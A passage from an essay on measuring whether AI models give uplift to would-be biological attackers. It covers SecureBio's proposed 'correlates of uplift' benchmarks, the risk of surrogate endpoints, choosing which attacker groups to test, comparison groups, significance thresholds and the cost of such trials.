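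The ranking is sensible as long as each study is a good example of its kind. SecureBio itself says that a trial with ten friends in a rented laboratory is hardly better than an anecdote, and if such a trial finds no effect, readers may take that as proof of safety. A careful benchmark would be better evidence. Even an attack might not be conclusive. SecureBio expects the first people to use AI in this way to be nearly capable of an attack already, so investigators would struggle to show that the model made the difference.

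SecureBio's most useful idea is to look for "correlates of uplift", named after the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection from disease. Researchers would search trial records for the points where a model's bad advice made people fail, then write benchmark questions about those points. If models that scored higher also helped people more in later trials, developers could use the questions as a cheap substitute for a trial.

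That would make the benchmark a surrogate endpoint, and it could fail as the heart drugs' surrogate did. Checking it would also take years. If researchers tested four models in two years and the benchmark ranked them in the same order as the trials, that would still be weak evidence, because a benchmark unrelated to the trial results would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching their order. Researchers could get evidence faster by testing several models in each trial, but they would need more participants.

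### Naming the attacker

A threshold such as "significant help" means little unless we know whom the model is helping. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states, each comparing what that group can do with and without the model. It describes the attacker's resources, such as money, training or a laboratory, as rungs on a ladder, some of which are already in place. A model that adds one rung may be decisive for a specialist who lacked only that one, but useless to a novice.

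The choice of whom to test can matter a lot. Suppose 1,000 novices and 50 specialists each make one attempt, and a model raises the novices' success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% and the specialists' from 10% to 20%. The model adds two successes among the novices and five among the specialists. The novices have the larger uplift ratio, 3 against 2, but a developer that tested only novices would miss most of the added danger.

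For biological attacks, Gupta and colleagues define a non-expert as someone who has passed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but has not completed a degree in biology. They also fix the criteria in advance and separate early warning signs from confirmed findings, so that a company can't choose its standard after seeing the results. Any such boundary is somewhat arbitrary, and attackers may fall outside it. A group might include both a novice and a biologist.

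A threshold needs to specify the comparison group as well as the attacker. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many thresholds compare a model with human ability without specifying whether the humans may use AI. If the comparison group has last year's model, a new model may seem to add little, even if the two models together have made people far more capable than they were with the internet alone.

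The same guidelines call for a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 before researchers claim a new effect. This would help keep false findings out of the literature. But the trial that needed 320 people in each group would then need about 540, and a smaller one would miss more real dangers. A developer deciding whether to switch on a filter should not wait for that standard, because with a 5% threshold for acting, it should act long before it is sure.

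Separate tests for each attacker would also multiply the cost. Righetti's twice-yearly trials would cover perhaps one kind of person and one kind of task at a time, and they could not include a hostile state as a participant. Anthropic's two existing thresholds, one for people with basic training and one for replacing rare experts, are a cruder version of the same idea. Volunteers can stand in for the first group fairly well, but for the second a company has to rely on a few specialists' opinions of what the model wrote.
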